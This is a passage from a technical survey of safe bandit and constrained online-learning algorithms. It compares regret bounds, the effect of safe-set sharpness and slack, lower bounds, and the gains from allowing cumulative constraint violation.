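which gives the familiar $1.41\Delta$ at 90 degrees and $5.8\Delta$ at 20 degrees.

The loss is larger at a cusp, where two sides meet at an angle of zero. Take the region $|y_2|\le y_1^2$ with $y_1$ between 0 and 1. At distance $s$ from the tip its half-width is $s^2$, so a circle of radius $\Delta$ fits only where $s$ is at least about $\sqrt\Delta$. With a margin of 0.01 the loss is about 0.1, and a margin 100 times smaller reduces the loss only by a factor of 10. A disc with a line segment sticking out of it is worse still, because any positive margin removes the whole segment.

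### Polytopes and convex sets

For a polytope in $m$ dimensions, Hutchinson and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Sharp}_D(\Delta)\le\sqrt m\,K\,\Delta$$

if the margin is an ordinary distance. The constant $K$ is the largest condition number among all choices of $m$ linearly independent constraint rows. A condition number is the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix stretches any vector, and it is large when the rows are nearly parallel. For two rows of length 1 that meet at an angle $\theta$ of at most 90 degrees, it equals $1/\tan(\theta/2)$. The bound is therefore exact for a square and gives $8.0\Delta$ instead of $5.8\Delta$ for a 20-degree corner.

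The bound can be much looser, because $K$ also covers pairs of sides that never meet. If one side of a square tilts by one degree, the condition number for that side and the opposite one is about 115. This raises the bound from $1.41\Delta$ to about $162\Delta$, although every corner still loses less than $1.43\Delta$ for small margins.

The loss is proportional to $\Delta$ for every convex set with an interior. The argument that avoided the corner constant for SO-PGD also works here, with the centre of the largest ball in the set as the safe starting action. If that ball has radius $H$, the sharpness is at most $\Delta/H$ times the diameter of the set. Hutchinson and colleagues prove a linear bound differently, by covering every point of the set with a polytope that lies inside it.

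They state the same bound for non-convex sets, provided that every point belongs to some polytope that has an interior and lies inside the set. Their proof has a gap, because it assumes that a minimum over infinitely many polytopes is positive. Take a square with infinitely many triangular spikes along one side, the $k$-th of them $2^{-k}$ high and $4^{-k}$ wide. Each spike is a polytope, so the condition holds. But a margin $\Delta$ removes every spike narrower than $2\Delta$, and the tallest of these has height of order $\sqrt\Delta$, as at a cusp. The linear bound does hold if the polytopes have a common minimum size and a common limit on $K$.

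### From shape to regret

The algorithm plays random actions for $T'$ rounds, all of them safe for every $\Theta$ whose rows have length at most $S$. In each later round it considers every action in the pessimistic set together with every matrix in the confidence set, and plays the action from the pair that promises the highest reward. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, its regret is at most

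$$2G\sqrt n\,LS\,T'+G\,(T-T')\,\mathrm{Sharp}_Y(\ell)+G\max(H,1)\,\beta_T\sqrt{8nd\,(T-T')\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\Big)},$$

$$\ell=\frac{2\sqrt2\,\beta_TL}{\sqrt{2\lambda+\lambda_-T'}} .$$

$Y$ is the set of responses in $E$ that the learner's actions can produce. The bound uses $Y$ rather than $E$ because the limits on the actions can add corners to the set. The error $\ell$ applies to each component separately, so the margin is a box rather than a ball, and $H$ is the largest such margin by which $Y$ can be shrunk without becoming empty. The learner must know $H$ or a lower bound on it, because the exploration phase must last long enough for $\ell$ to fall below $H$.

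Suppose the sharpness of $Y$ is of order $\Delta^q$. Since $\ell$ is of order $1/\sqrt{T'}$ up to logarithms, the bound becomes

$$T'+T\,(T')^{-q/2}+\sqrt T .$$

The two terms that depend on $T'$ balance at $T'=T^{2/(2+q)}$, where both are of order $T^{2/(2+q)}$. Every set loses at least $\Delta$ at its edge, so $q$ is at most 1 and the $\sqrt T$ term never dominates. Hutchinson and colleagues work out the case $q=1$, which gives $\tilde O(T^{2/3})$.

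| Where the best response lies | Distance lost to a margin $\Delta$ | Loss at $\Delta=0.01$ | Explore-first regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| edge of a disc | $\Delta$ | 0.010 | $T^{2/3}$ |
| 90-degree corner | $1.41\Delta$ | 0.014 | $T^{2/3}$ |
| 20-degree corner | $5.8\Delta$ | 0.058 | $T^{2/3}$ |
| cusp $\lvert y_2\rvert\le y_1^2$ | about $\sqrt\Delta$ | 0.10 | $T^{4/5}$ |
| end of a segment of length 1 on a disc | $1+\Delta$ | 1.01 | $T$ |

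Over a million rounds, $T^{4/5}$ is more than six times $T^{2/3}$. A sharper corner raises the constant but leaves the exponent unchanged.

These exponents come partly from the separate exploration phase. Hutchinson and colleagues later removed that phase for polytopes with OSOCO and reached $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$. A rough calculation suggests a similar gain at a cusp. Let $w_t$ be the learner's uncertainty about the action it plays in round $t$. If the learner loses about $w_t^q$ in that round, and the squares of the $w_t$ sum to a logarithmic term, then the total loss is at most of order $T^{1-q/2}$, or $T^{3/4}$ at the cusp. This assumes that the learner can scale its target back towards the safe starting action without leaving the safe set, which many non-convex sets do not allow.

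Hutchinson and colleagues tested their algorithm on three octahedra, one regular and the others stretched to two and three times its length along one axis. The reward was the coordinate along that axis, so the best response was the tip. An error of $\Delta$ in every component then lowers the reward by $3\Delta$, $5\Delta$ and $7\Delta$, respectively. They ran six trials of 1,000 rounds for each set, with 100 rounds of exploration, and found that the regret after exploration depended on the sharpness of the set. The comparison doesn't fully isolate sharpness, because they intended the largest ball inside each octahedron to have radius 10, but their formula for the sets gives radii of 5.8, 6.7 and 6.9. The experiment also provides little evidence about the rate, because it used a single horizon and only polytopes.

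### Two oracles

With a linear response, a few safe actions in different directions are enough to estimate the response to every action. Sridharan and Yoo do not assume linearity. Their learner knows only that the constraint function $g^*$ belongs to a given class $\mathcal G$, which may contain linear functions, neural networks or a short list of candidates. An action $x$ is safe if $g^*(x)\le0$. The loss may change in every round, and the learner sees the full loss function afterwards. They also allow a context, such as a patient's age, that varies between rounds and affects both the loss and the constraint. The formulas here omit it for simplicity.

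The algorithm uses two subroutines, which they call oracles because the analysis relies only on their guarantees. A regression oracle predicts the constraint value of each played action from the noisy readings. Its predictions $\hat z_t$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{t\le T}\big(\hat z_t-g^*(x_t)\big)^2\le B$$

with high probability. For linear functions in $d$ dimensions, $B$ is of order $d\log T$, and for a finite class it is of order $\log|\mathcal G|$. The readings can also be yes-or-no outcomes whose probability depends on the constraint value, in which case logistic regression does the job.

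The learner keeps every function that is consistent with the safe starting actions and stays close to the predictions,

$$\mathcal G_t=\Big\{g\in\mathcal G_0:\ \sum_{s<t}\big(g(x_s)-\hat z_s\big)^2\le B\Big\}.$$

This is the confidence set for a general class. As in the linear case, it gives an optimistic set $\mathcal O_t$ and a pessimistic set $\mathcal P_t$.

The other subroutine, a learning oracle, chooses targets. In each round it receives $\mathcal O_t$ and returns a probability distribution $\tilde p_t$ over it. $C_T$ is the oracle's regret against the best action that belongs to every optimistic set. Sridharan and Yoo prove that a suitable oracle exists for general bounded losses, but their proof does not construct one.

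The paper's algorithm for linear losses runs gradient descent on the convex hull of $\mathcal O_t$, writes the resulting point as a mixture of at most $d+1$ actions in $\mathcal O_t$, and draws one of them at random. In the earlier example of a set with a gap, the point $(2,0)$ lies between the optimistic actions $(2,0.5)$ and $(2,-0.5)$, so the learner would flip a coin between them. Because the loss is linear, the expected loss is the same as at $(2,0)$. The algorithm needs no restarts when the sets change, because the best safe action stays inside all of them and each projection never moves the learner farther from it.

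### How many surprises are possible

The learner's uncertainty about an action $x$ is the width

$$W_t(x)=\sup_{g,g'\in\mathcal G_t}\big[g(x)-g'(x)\big].$$

If $x$ is in the optimistic set, its constraint value exceeds the limit by at most the width $W_t(x)$. The width also measures how informative a reading at $x$ can be, since the reading cannot distinguish between functions that agree at $x$.

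Sridharan and Yoo bound the total width over a run using the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced for bandits in 2013. An action is $\epsilon$-independent of earlier actions if two functions in the class can differ by more than $\epsilon$ on it while their squared differences on the earlier actions sum to at most $\epsilon^2$. The eluder dimension $\mathcal E(\epsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed $\epsilon' \ge \epsilon$, every action is $\epsilon'$-independent of those before it.

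The eluder dimension is of order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ for linear functions. For a finite class, it is at most the number of functions minus one, and some classes reach this maximum. Suppose a learner has 1,000 untested actions, exactly one of which is unsafe. The class then has 1,000 functions, each equal to 1 at one action and −1 at the others. A safe reading at an untested action rules out only one function, so the eluder dimension is 999.

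The width can exceed $\epsilon$ in at most $(4B/\epsilon^2+1)\,\mathcal E(\epsilon)$ rounds. Adding up the rounds at every scale gives

$$\sum_{t\le T}W_t(x_t)\le U_T=\inf_{\alpha>0}\Big\{\alpha T+\frac{20\,B\,\mathcal E(\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

For linear functions $U_T$ is $\tilde O(d\sqrt T)$. The bound does the same job as the elliptic potential lemma in the analysis of OSOCO.

### The price of moving to a safe action

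The learner cannot play its targets because some of them may be unsafe. Instead, it applies a map $M$ that turns the distribution $\tilde p_t$ over the optimistic set into a distribution over the pessimistic set, and draws its action from the new distribution. The map is needed only because the constraint must hold in every round. Sridharan and Yoo show that a learner that only has to keep the total violation small can play the targets directly.

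The measure $V_\kappa$ compares what the map costs with what the learner gets for it:

$$V_\kappa(t)=\sup_{\ell}\Big\{\mathbb E_{x\sim M(\tilde p_t)}[\ell(x)]-\mathbb E_{\tilde x\sim\tilde p_t}[\ell(\tilde x)]\Big\}-\kappa\,\mathbb E_{x\sim M(\tilde p_t)}\big[W_t(x)\big],$$

where the supremum is over all losses that can occur. The expression in braces is the extra loss from playing safe actions in place of the targets. The other term credits the learner with $\kappa$ for each unit of width at the action it plays. If $V_\kappa(t)$ is zero or negative, the learner gives up loss only when it can learn something in return.

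With probability at least $1-3\delta$, every action is safe and

$$R_T\le\inf_{\kappa>0}\Big\{\sum_{t\le T}V_\kappa(t)+\kappa\,U_T\Big\}+C_T+\sqrt{2T\log(1/\delta)} .$$

The proof follows the same pattern as OSOCO's. Apart from random variation in the draws, the learner's loss exceeds that of its targets by at most the sum over rounds of $V_\kappa(t)+\kappa W_t(x_t)$, and the targets have regret $C_T$.

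For a given $\kappa$, the best map minimises $V_\kappa(t)$ over all distributions on the pessimistic set. Sridharan and Yoo note that this minimisation is computable, but not efficiently. The right $\kappa$ depends on the problem, and in a 2024 preprint they propose choosing it with the bandit algorithm EXP3, which would pick among about ten candidate values for a million rounds. Their argument for using EXP3 is incomplete. EXP3 competes with the actions that the best $\kappa$ would have chosen, but $U_T$ bounds the widths only at actions the learner has played. If EXP3 seldom uses the best $\kappa$, the actions it would have chosen may stay uncertain.

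### Where a simple map is enough

For a linear constraint $a^\top x\le b$, the map is the same scaling step as OSOCO's. Suppose that $\|a\|\le1$ and that the learner knows all actions of length at most $b$ to be safe. OSOCO's bound on the scaling factor becomes $\gamma\ge b/(b+W_t(\tilde x))$ for a target $\tilde x$, so the ratio of the extra loss to the width at the played action is at most

$$\frac{GL(1-\gamma)}{\gamma\,W_t(\tilde x)}\le\frac{GL}{b}.$$

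With $\kappa=GL/b$, $V_\kappa(t)$ is never positive, and for linear losses the regret is

$$R_T=O\Big(\frac db\,\sqrt T\,\log\frac{T}{d\delta}\Big).$$

With $m$ linear constraints, the bound grows by a factor of $m$. The number of constraints enters OSOCO's bound only through a logarithm.

The same scaling works if the constraint value passes through a known increasing curve $\sigma$ with $\sigma(0)=0$, but the required $\kappa$ grows by a factor of $\bar c/\underline c^2$, where $\underline c$ and $\bar c$ are the smallest and largest slopes of $\sigma$. For the logistic curve, shifted to pass through zero and with arguments between −1 and 1, this factor is about 6.5.

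Actions in a finite list can't be scaled, so Sridharan and Yoo instead assume that any two functions in $\mathcal G_0$ differ by at least $\Delta_0$ on some starting action. The learner plays the action with the greatest width until only one function remains, then follows the learning oracle. Their formula maximizes width over the whole list, which could include unsafe actions, so the learner has to restrict the choice to $\mathcal P_t$. Setting $\kappa=1/\Delta_0$ is enough.

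The general bound is loose in this case. With ten candidate functions, $\Delta_0=0.5$ and $B=\log 10$, the learner identifies the right function within about 340 rounds, regardless of the horizon, but the term $\kappa U_T$ in the bound is about 81,000 for a million rounds. The assumption is also strong, since it lets the learner identify the whole constraint from the starting actions alone.

### When safe actions reveal too little

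Sridharan and Yoo give an example that has both oracles and a small eluder dimension but allows no learning. The constraint is $a^\top x\le0$ for an unknown vector $a$ of length at most 1, and the only action known to be safe is $x=0$. Playing $x=0$ returns only noise, so the learner gets no information about $a$. Any other action $x$ would be unsafe if $a$ pointed in the same direction, so the pessimistic set contains only 0 in every round. If some other safe action is better by 1 per round, the learner's regret over $T$ rounds is $T$.

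Sridharan and Yoo extend this to a general impossibility result. It assumes normally distributed noise, no contexts, and a fixed, known loss that is the same for every unsafe action as for the best safe action. Suppose that for some $\kappa$ and some $c>0$, the long-run average of $V_\kappa(t)$ is at least $c$ whatever map the learner uses. They argue that there is then a set $P^*$ of safe actions that includes all the starting actions and whose best action is worse than the best safe action by at least $c$. The set is also non-expandable, meaning that for every action outside it, the class contains a function that matches $g^*$ on $P^*$ and makes that action unsafe.

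$P^*$ is the set of actions that a learner eventually certifies if it keeps playing the certified action with the greatest width. Because the eluder dimension is finite, these widths shrink to zero, and the learner comes to know the constraint on every action it can certify. The value of $\kappa$ has no effect in the limit because the widths are then zero. Even a learner that knew the exact constraint value of every action in $P^*$ from the start could not certify a better action, so its regret is at least $cT$.

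The SafeOpt example with two safe regions fits this pattern. There, $P^*$ is the set of 39 actions the learner can reach from its seed, and $c = 1$.

The impossibility result is limited because its proof assumes that a safe learner plays only certified actions, whereas per-round feasibility allows a failure probability $\delta$. In the earlier example, there are 1,000 untested actions, one of them unsafe, each with a loss of 0, and a single action known to be safe, with a loss of 1. The safe action's constraint value is the same whichever of the others is unsafe, so that action alone is a non-expandable set, and the theorem gives regret $T$. But a learner could pick one of the 1,000 at random and play it in every round. It would break the limit with probability 0.001, well below $\delta=0.05$, and otherwise have no regret.

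Gambling does not help in the other two examples. When 0 is the only known safe action, any other action is unsafe for half of all directions of $a$. A learner that leaves 0 with probability $p$ therefore breaks the limit with probability at least $p/2$ for some $a$, so $p$ can be at most $2\delta$. In the SafeOpt example, a single function that matches the data makes every action outside $P^*$ unsafe, so the learner can leave $P^*$ with probability at most $\delta$.

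### What the lower bound leaves open

The lower bound is asymptotic because $P^*$ exists only as a limit. After any finite number of noisy readings, the learner is still uncertain which actions it can certify, and the proof requires that uncertainty to vanish. The result can therefore distinguish linear from sublinear regret, but it gives no rate. If the sum of $V_\kappa(t)$ grew like $T^{0.9}$, the upper bound would be of that order, but the lower bound would not show whether regret must grow that fast.

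Regret can also be linear without a non-expandable set. Suppose the set is a disc with a segment sticking out, and the best response is at the far end of the segment. A learner that knew $\Theta$ exactly could aim at that point. But noisy readings never give exact knowledge, and even a small error could put the response outside the segment, so a safe learner has to stay in the disc.

For linear constraints, the asymptotic lower bound resolves only the case $b=0$, where learning is impossible. When $b$ is small but positive, the upper bound grows like $1/b$, and the lower bound cannot establish whether that growth is necessary.

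## How much the slack of the safe starting action matters, 2021–2026

For linear constraints, regret must grow like $1/b$ as the slack $b$ shrinks, at least when the best action lies on the constraint boundary and far from the starting action. Some algorithms have much higher regret.

The slack of the safe starting action matters in three ways. It limits how far the learner can explore before it has any data. The regret bound divides the learner's uncertainty by the slack, because an error of 0.01 matters more when the whole margin is 0.1 than when it is 1. For some algorithms, the slack also determines how long the horizon must be before the bound applies. In each case, only the slack's size relative to the noise and the slope of the constraint matters, because changing the constraint's units rescales all three and leaves the problem the same.

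### How far the learner can explore

Inside the initial safe ball of radius $b_{\min}/S$, the constraint value differs from its value at the starting action by at most $b_{\min}$, so the signal in the readings is no larger than the slack. A learner with half the slack therefore needs four times as many readings for the same precision. Khezeli and Bitar need slack for the same reason in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019), where every action must earn a minimum expected reward. Their learner can safely explore near its baseline action only if the required minimum is strictly below a known lower bound on that action's reward.

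A small ball slows the learner only while the learner stays inside it. Suppose the action is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the constraint value is $0.1x$ with a limit of 0.1. The slack at 0 is then 0.1, and $x=1$ is exactly on the limit. The learner knows only that the slope is at most 1, so it starts at $x=0.1$. The noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the learner allows for two standard errors. For simplicity, suppose its estimates are exact.

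After 25 readings at 0.1, the learner knows that the slope is at most 0.5 and can play 0.2. Another 45 readings at 0.2 lower the bound to 0.25, and 400 readings at 0.4 lower it to 0.125, so the learner can play 0.8 after 470 rounds. If it had stayed at 0.1, it would have needed 6,400 readings to reach 0.8. SO-PGD stays inside the ball for its whole exploration phase, while OSOCO plays longer actions as soon as it can certify them.

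### The horizon that SO-PGD needs

The regret bound of Chaudhary and Kalathil holds only if

$$T\ \ge\ \left(\frac{\sqrt8\,\beta_T L}{\gamma\,\sigma_\zeta\,b_{\min}}\right)^3,\qquad \gamma=\frac{b_{\min}}{S}.$$

Since $\gamma$ is itself proportional to the slack, the required horizon grows like $b_{\min}^{-6}$, and halving the slack multiplies it by 64.

The condition comes from the shrunk polytope, which must at least contain the starting action. That requires the margin $\tau$ to be no larger than $b_{\min}$. After $T_0$ exploration rounds, $\tau$ is at most $\sqrt8\,\beta_T L/(\gamma\sigma_\zeta\sqrt{T_0})$, so the learner needs

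$$T_0\ \ge\ \frac{8\,\beta_T^2L^2S^2}{\sigma_\zeta^2\,b_{\min}^4}.$$

Halving the slack halves the length of the learner's exploratory steps, so it needs four times as many exploration rounds to reach the same error. It must also halve that error, which raises the total to 16 times as many. SO-PGD explores for $T_0=T^{2/3}$ rounds, so the whole run must be $16^{3/2}=64$ times as long.

In two dimensions with one constraint, $L=S=1$, noise $R=0.1$, $\lambda=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and exploration in uniformly random directions, the theorem requires about 400,000 rounds when the slack is 0.2 and about 34 million when it is 0.1. The ratio is more than 64 because $\beta_T$ also grows slowly with the horizon.

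The theorem requires many more rounds than the algorithm seems to need in practice. In Chaudhary and Kalathil's test on a triangle, the starting action had a slack of 0.25 and the run lasted 10,000 rounds. With the noise and regularisation of their main simulations, the theorem would require about 1.3 million rounds for this problem. They still saw no violations, and regret divided by $t^{2/3}$ levelled off.

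The required horizon grows quickly as the slack shrinks, partly because the exploration length is fixed at $T_0=T^{2/3}$, although a learner with little slack should explore for longer. If we bound the distance to the shrunk polytope using the slack $b_{\min}$ instead of the unknown corner constant, the regret is of order $T_0+T/(b_{\min}^2\sqrt{T_0})$, which is smallest when $T_0$ is of order $T^{2/3}b_{\min}^{-4/3}$. With this choice, the required horizon grows only as $b_{\min}^{-4}$, so halving the slack multiplies it by 16.

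### Slack in the regret bounds

OSOCO has no such threshold, since the theorem of Hutchinson and colleagues holds for every $T\ge3$. But a bound can hold without being useful. Regret can never exceed $DGT$, and the cost of safety in their bound falls below this trivial value only when

$$T\ \ge\ \frac{48\,d\,\beta_T^2\log T}{b_{\min}^2}.$$

In the example above, this takes about 190,000 rounds with a slack of 0.2 and about 870,000 with a slack of 0.1. Halving the slack doubles the extra regret due to the safety requirement and multiplies the waiting time by a little more than four, whereas SO-PGD's waiting time grows by a factor of more than 64.

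| Algorithm | What the slack is | Main term of the regret bound | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-PGD (Chaudhary and Kalathil) | smallest margin $b_{\min}$ of the starting action | $T^{2/3}/b_{\min}$, times a constant for the shape of the safe set | $T$ at least of order $b_{\min}^{-6}$ |
| OSOCO (Hutchinson and colleagues) | smallest margin $b_{\min}$ of the starting action | $d\sqrt T/b_{\min}$ | $T\ge3$ |
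| scaling map (Sridharan and Yoo) | radius $b$ of a ball of actions known to be safe | $d\sqrt T/b$ | none |
| OPLB (Pacchiano and colleagues) | limit minus the cost of the safe action, $\tau-c_0$ | $d\sqrt T/(\tau-c_0)$ | none if $c_0$ is known |
| LC-LUCB (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*) | limit minus the cost of the safe action, $\tau-c_0$ | $\big(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\big)\,d\sqrt T$ | none if $c_0$ and $r_0$ are known |

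The table leaves out logarithms and constants. LC-LUCB, unlike OPLB, keeps every action within the limit with high probability.

The bound for LC-LUCB also depends on $r_0$, the reward of the safe action, because of the condition $\kappa\ge1+2r^*/b$ for the bonus. The derivation of that condition placed the safe action at the origin, so $r^*$ was the reward the learner could gain over it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gain is at most $1-r_0$, and $\kappa=1+2(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$ is enough. With a slack of 0.1, this gives $\kappa=21$ if the safe action earns nothing and $\kappa=3$ if it earns 0.9. A company whose current system already performs well therefore loses little by starting close to the limit.

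### Lower bounds

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound for choosing among $K$ separate options when the limit applies to each policy's average cost. With $b=\tau-c_0$, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

$$\max\Big(\sqrt{KT},\ \frac1{b^2}\Big).$$

The term $1/b^2$ in the lower bound does not grow with the horizon, so it matters only when the horizon is short. With $K = 4$ options and a slack of $b = 0.1$, it equals 100, and $\sqrt{KT}$ overtakes it after 2,500 rounds. After a million rounds, the lower bound is of order 2,000, while the upper bound for this problem, $\sqrt{KT}/b$, is of order 20,000. For long horizons, the two bounds differ by a factor of $1/b$ because only the upper bound depends on the slack.

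A simple two-case argument gives a stronger lower bound. Let the action $x$ be between 0 and 1, with known reward $x$, and let the constraint limit be $b$. In case A the constraint value is $bx$, so $x=1$ is safe and optimal. In case B it is $(b+\epsilon)x$, so only actions up to $b/(b+\epsilon)$ are safe. In both cases the learner starts at $x=0$ with slack $b$.

The readings in the two cases differ by at most $\epsilon$ in each round. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart from data. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $\epsilon=\sigma/\sqrt T$, the divergence between the two records is at most $T\epsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)=1/2$. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most 1/2 between the cases.

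In case B, a learner that meets the safety requirement with $\delta=0.05$ stays at or below $b/(b+\epsilon)$ in all rounds with probability at least 0.95. In case A it must therefore do the same with probability at least 0.45, and its regret is then at least

$$T\Big(1-\frac{b}{b+\epsilon}\Big)=\frac{\sigma\sqrt T}{b+\sigma/\sqrt T}.$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and a million rounds, this is about 1,000 for a slack of 0.1 and 2,000 for a slack of 0.05.

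The bounds for OSOCO, Sridharan and Yoo's scaling map, and LC-LUCB therefore have the right dependence on $T$ and the slack, up to logarithms. The same argument applies to OPLB if $x$ is the probability of choosing the second of two options. The argument involves only one unknown number, so it doesn't determine how the slack combines with the dimension or the number of options. It also shows that SO-PGD's stronger dependence on the slack comes from the algorithm and its analysis.

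A small slack makes regret large here because the constraint rises slowly, so the learner can move far from the start before reaching the limit. If the slope were close to 1, a slack of 0.1 would put the best action only 0.1 away from the start, and the same argument would give a lower bound of order $\sigma\sqrt T$ with no factor $1/b$. The important quantity is the reward the learner can gain over the starting action, divided by the slack. The same ratio appears in the bound for LC-LUCB. When the slack is zero and the readings are noisy, no algorithm can achieve $\sqrt T$ regret without violating the constraint.

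### Estimating an unknown slack

The methods in the table use the slack or the constraint value at the starting action, but someone may know that an action is safe without knowing by how much. In that case, Pacchiano and colleagues have the learner repeat the action until a simple stopping rule indicates that it has estimated the slack to within a factor of 2.

Suppose that after $n$ plays the average reading is $\bar y$, and that its error is at most

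$$w=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with high probability. The learner can stop as soon as $\tau-\bar y\ge3w$ and take $\hat b=\tau-\bar y-w$ as its estimate. The true slack $b$ lies between $\hat b$ and $\hat b+2w$. Since $\hat b$ is at least $2w$ at that point, it is at least half the true slack and never more than all of it.

The learner stops playing the starting action once $w$ has fallen to between $b/2$ and $b/4$, which takes between $8\log(1/\delta)/b^2$ and $32\log(1/\delta)/b^2$ plays. Halving the slack $b$ quadruples both bounds. Each play loses the difference in reward between the best policy and the starting action, but over a long horizon the total loss is smaller than the $\sqrt T/b$ term.

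An estimate within a factor of 2 is accurate enough for setting the bonus $\kappa$, which is then at most about twice as large as it needs to be. But a learner that treated $\hat b$ as its whole margin could give up half of the true margin in every later round, and its regret would grow in proportion to $T$. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore have the learner keep estimating the cost in all directions, including that of the starting action, and use the repeated readings as its first data.

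### Slack that exploration uses up

In the problems so far, the learner has the same slack in every round, however it acted before. If it can explore within that slack, it can collect as much information as it needs by exploring for long enough. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt* (Saligrama, 2026) studies systems in which exploration permanently reduces the slack, and shows that regret can then be linear.

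His main example is a device with a limited amount of thermal headroom. In each round the controller chooses a command $u_t$ between 0 and $U$ and earns a reward of $u_t$. The headroom starts at $d_0$ and changes according to

$$d_{t+1}=d_t-\theta u_t^2,$$

and it must never fall below zero. The controller sees a noisy reading $y_t=\theta u_t+\xi_t$, where $\xi_t$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A healthy device has $\theta=0$ and can run at full power forever. A worn device has a known $\theta_{\rm high}>0$, and the controller does not know which kind it has.

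As long as the controller stays safe for a worn device, its squared commands sum to at most $d_0/\theta_{\rm high}$. It then earns the most by spreading the headroom evenly over all rounds, for a total reward of $\sqrt{Td_0/\theta_{\rm high}}$. With $d_0=\theta_{\rm high}=U=1$ and a million rounds, that total is 1,000, compared with 1,000,000 for a controller that knows the device is healthy.

To earn more, the controller has to give a command that would overheat a worn device. Saligrama calls this step commitment. The controller must have its evidence before that command, because the reading the command produces comes too late to justify it. Each earlier command provides evidence of $\theta_{\rm high}^2u_t^2/(2\sigma^2)$, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Over all rounds before commitment this adds up to at most

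$$\frac{\theta_{\rm high}^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{d_0}{\theta_{\rm high}}=\frac{\theta_{\rm high}\,d_0}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This limit does not depend on the horizon, because the evidence and the lost headroom are both proportional to $u_t^2$. Exploring more gently for longer therefore does not help the controller.

Saligrama requires the probability of a violation to be at most $1/T^2$. The controller then needs evidence of about $2\log T$ to commit reliably, which is 27.6 for a million rounds. With $\sigma=0.5$ and the other numbers as above, it can collect at most 2. His general bound implies that on a healthy device the controller fails to commit with probability at least

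$$\tfrac12e^{-2}-\frac1{T^2}\approx0.068.$$

Its expected regret is therefore at least about 68,000, and it grows in proportion to $T$.

That bound is loose in this example. For normal noise, all the evidence the controller can collect is no more informative than a single reading whose mean differs by two standard deviations between the two devices. A controller that must keep the probability of a violation below $10^{-12}$ would almost never commit. With a fixed $\delta=0.05$, it would fail to commit on a healthy device at least 36 percent of the time. Four times as much headroom would lower that minimum to about 1 percent, but the regret would still be linear. Under Saligrama's safety requirement, the headroom would have to grow with $\log T$ to remove this obstacle to sublinear regret over long horizons.

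He describes two variants with the same outcome. In the first, commands range from $-U$ to $U$ and the reward is $|u_t|$. The sign makes no difference because both the lost headroom and the evidence depend on $u_t^2$. In the second, which concerns an aircraft structure, the controller sees a noisy flutter signal with mean $\theta u_t^2$, and each command uses up $\theta^2u_t^4$ of a fatigue budget. The evidence from a command is $\theta^2u_t^4/(2\sigma^2)$, so the total evidence is at most $d_0/(2\sigma^2)$, whatever the value of $\theta$.

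These results depend on evidence and wear rising at the same rate. Suppose the reading in the first example still had mean $\theta u_t$, but the headroom fell by $\theta u_t^4$. A controller could then give the small command $u=(d_0/(\theta_{\rm high}T))^{1/4}$ in every round without overheating a worn device. The sum of $u^2$ over the run would be $\sqrt{Td_0/\theta_{\rm high}}$, so the evidence would grow like $\sqrt T$, far more than the $2\log T$ required.

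Safe commands distinguish the two devices here, but the controller runs out of headroom before it can tell them apart well enough. In the impossibility result of Sridharan and Yoo, safe actions could never provide the missing information.

Saligrama also proves that regret is linear for a linear system with quadratic costs in which an unknown input direction uses up the margin. He shows that the controller can avoid linear regret if it can repeat a safe experiment that keeps providing information and returns the system to a state from which it can continue safely. In his braking example, braking as hard as possible is both safe and informative, and the controller achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

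## What is gained by allowing some violation, 2024–2026

When the constraint must hold in every round, the learner scales its targets back until it can certify that they are feasible, which adds regret that grows like one over the slack. If the learner only has to keep its cumulative violation small, it can skip this scaling. Several papers study the same kind of unknown constraint and work out how much this reduces regret and how large the violation becomes.

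### Playing the target itself

Sridharan and Yoo analyse the relaxed problem with the same unknown function $g^*$ and the same noisy readings as in their main theorem. In each round the learner computes the optimistic set, passes it to the learning oracle and plays whatever action the oracle draws. It needs neither a pessimistic set nor a map to safe actions. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, and apart from random variation in the draws,

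$$R_T\le C_T\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t\le T}g^*(x_t)\le U_T,$$

where $C_T$ is the oracle's regret and $U_T$ is the bound on the total width. In the per-round theorem, $U_T$ added to the regret. Here it bounds the violation instead, and the regret contains no safety term at all.

An action in the optimistic set exceeds the limit by at most its width $W_t(x_t)$, so summing the widths over the rounds proves the lemma. The lemma bounds the sum of the signed excesses, in which safe rounds can offset unsafe ones. Because widths are never negative, the same argument also bounds the sum of the positive excesses. It also limits the number of large violations. For a linear constraint, the excess can be larger than $\epsilon$ in only about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds, up to logarithms, however long the run.

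In the one-dimensional example with the unknown slope 0.8, the optimistic set reached up to 1.83 after four readings at 0.5. A learner that plays 1.83 gets a true constraint value of 1.47, which is 47 percent over the limit of 1. It learns about as much from this play as the cautious learner learned from four plays at 0.9, because the information in a reading grows with the square of the action. If the reading has no error, the optimistic set then reaches only 1.50, and the next play exceeds the limit by 0.2. With the loss $-x$, both plays have a lower loss than the best safe action, so regret falls while violation accumulates.

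In the example where the learner was stuck at 0, the only action known to be safe, a learner that may violate the constraint achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ with a total excess of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, and neither bound depends on the slack.

The two-case example from the previous section, with constraint values $bx$ and $(b+\epsilon)x$, shows how much regret a learner can avoid by allowing some violation when the slack is small but positive. With a slack of 0.1, satisfying the constraint in every round forced regret of about 1,000 over a million rounds. A learner that always plays $x=1$ has no regret in either case. In the second case it exceeds the limit by $\epsilon=0.0001$ per round, or 100 in total, and halving the slack would not change this excess.

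### Bandits that are optimistic twice

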